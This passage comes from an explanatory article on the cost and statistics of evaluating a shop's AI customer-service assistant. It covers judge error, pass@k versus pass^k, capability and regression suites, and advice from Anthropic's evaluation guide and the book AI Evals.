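| 3,200 separate prompts per version | 32,000 | $4,570 | $768 | $9.60 |

The sample sizes assume a grader that makes no mistakes. With the judge in the earlier example, which passes 95% of compliant replies and catches 60% of violations, the two-point rise would show up as only 1.1 points, and the shop would need about 11,600 separate prompts per version instead of 3,200. A cheap judge could grade those replies for about $35, but it would be harder to find 23,200 different customer messages.

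Random changes in verdicts also reduce the benefit of shared prompts, because they make some messages seem fixed or broken when nothing has changed. In MCJudgeBench, two identical runs of GPT-5.2 disagreed on 7.4% of constraints, which is more than the 6% of messages on which the two versions differed in the first example.

Running many comparisons also produces false positives. If none of the shop's 200 changes made any difference, about ten would still pass a 5% significance test, and about five of those would look like improvements. Some of the apparent progress over a year will be luck, even before the shop starts overfitting to its test set.

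Whether a two-point rise is worth this much effort depends on what the violations cost. If the assistant sends 100,000 replies a year, a two-point rise would prevent 2,000 violations. If these were promised refund dates, at the earlier figure of $20 each, preventing them would save $40,000. If they were overlong replies at 50 cents each, it would save $1,000, which is less than the cost of having raters confirm the improvement.

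### Repeated trials

The cost model has so far assumed one reply per prompt. For several attempts, Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. With three attempts at the 75% success rate in Anthropic's example, pass^k is only 42%, but pass@k is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%.

Pass@k, which requires at least one of k attempts to succeed, suits a tool whose user can pick the best of several drafts. Anthropic recommends pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, for products that deal with customers. A customer who sends the shop three messages needs three compliant replies.

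The 42% applies if every prompt has the same 75% chance of passing. An average of 75% could also mean that the assistant always passes three-quarters of the prompts and always fails the rest, in which case it would pass all three attempts on 75% of the prompts. One run can't distinguish these cases. They need different fixes, because a prompt that always fails usually indicates a missing or misunderstood instruction.

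Three attempts instead of one would add $85,680 to the raters' bill and $180 to the cheap judge's. If the only aim is a more precise pass rate, the money is usually better spent on new prompts than on repeats, because even a hundred attempts at one message don't show how the model handles other customers' messages. Repeats help more when two versions answer the same messages, because much of the remaining noise then comes from variation between runs.

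### How product teams divide the work

Few teams start with 3,200 prompts. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, the source of the two measures above, says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough at first, because early changes tend to have large effects. With 50 prompts per version, a team could reliably detect a rise from 60% to about 85%, which is a plausible gain if the first prompt was badly written. A mature assistant that already passes 90% of the time can't improve that much, so detecting its smaller gains takes more prompts.

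Anthropic suggests taking these first tasks from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks developers already do by hand. It also separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks the product still often fails, so its pass rate should start low. Once the product passes one of these tasks reliably, the team can move it to the regression suite, which contains tasks the product already handles. That suite's pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something has broken.

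*AI Evals* seems to disagree. It warns that a team passing all its tests probably isn't challenging its system enough, and suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. That is good advice for a capability suite but not for the shop's JSON rule, where a 70% pass rate would leave 30% of customers without a reply.

The two guides disagree about when to write tests. Anthropic recommends building them before the product can pass them. *AI Evals* generally advises against this, because developers can't predict how a language model will fail and may waste time on failures that never happen. It makes an exception for specific constraints, such as a rule never to mention competitors. The shop's refund rule is one of these, so the shop could sensibly test it from the first day and wait for real failures before writing broader tests.

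Anthropic describes two companies that took different routes:

- **Descript**, which makes a video-editing assistant, tests whether the assistant avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. It began with manual grading and moved to model judges, using criteria written by the product team and periodic checks against human grades. It now runs separate suites for quality and for regressions.
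- **Bolt**, whose product builds apps, started testing after it already had many users. Over three months it built a system that analyses the generated code, has other agents try out the apps in a browser, and uses model judges for behaviour such as instruction following.

Neither case includes costs or results, and Anthropic sells the models that such companies use, so these examples show what teams do but are weak evidence that it is worth the cost. Anthropic also claims that teams with tests can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them spend weeks checking it by hand. If that is right, the time saved may be worth more to the shop than anything in the cost table, since new models now appear every few months.

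*AI Evals* reports that evaluation and studying failures take 60–80% of development time on its authors' own projects, and that most of this work is reading outputs. The shop's 84 hours of staff time for its three judge prompts would be a small part of an evaluation effort of that size. For teams without infrastructure, *AI Evals* suggests that one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. It also advises reading 10 to 20 conversations a week between larger reviews of at least 100, typically held every two to four weeks.

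Someone also has to be responsible for the tests. Anthropic found that it worked best to have a dedicated team run the shared software while product teams and subject experts contributed most of the tasks. At the shop, an engineer might maintain the code that runs the tests while the support staff, who know what customers ask, add new messages. *AI Evals* advises running tests less often or retiring them once they always pass, and dropping model judges sooner than code because they cost more to keep. The shop might as well keep its word counter, since it costs so little to run.
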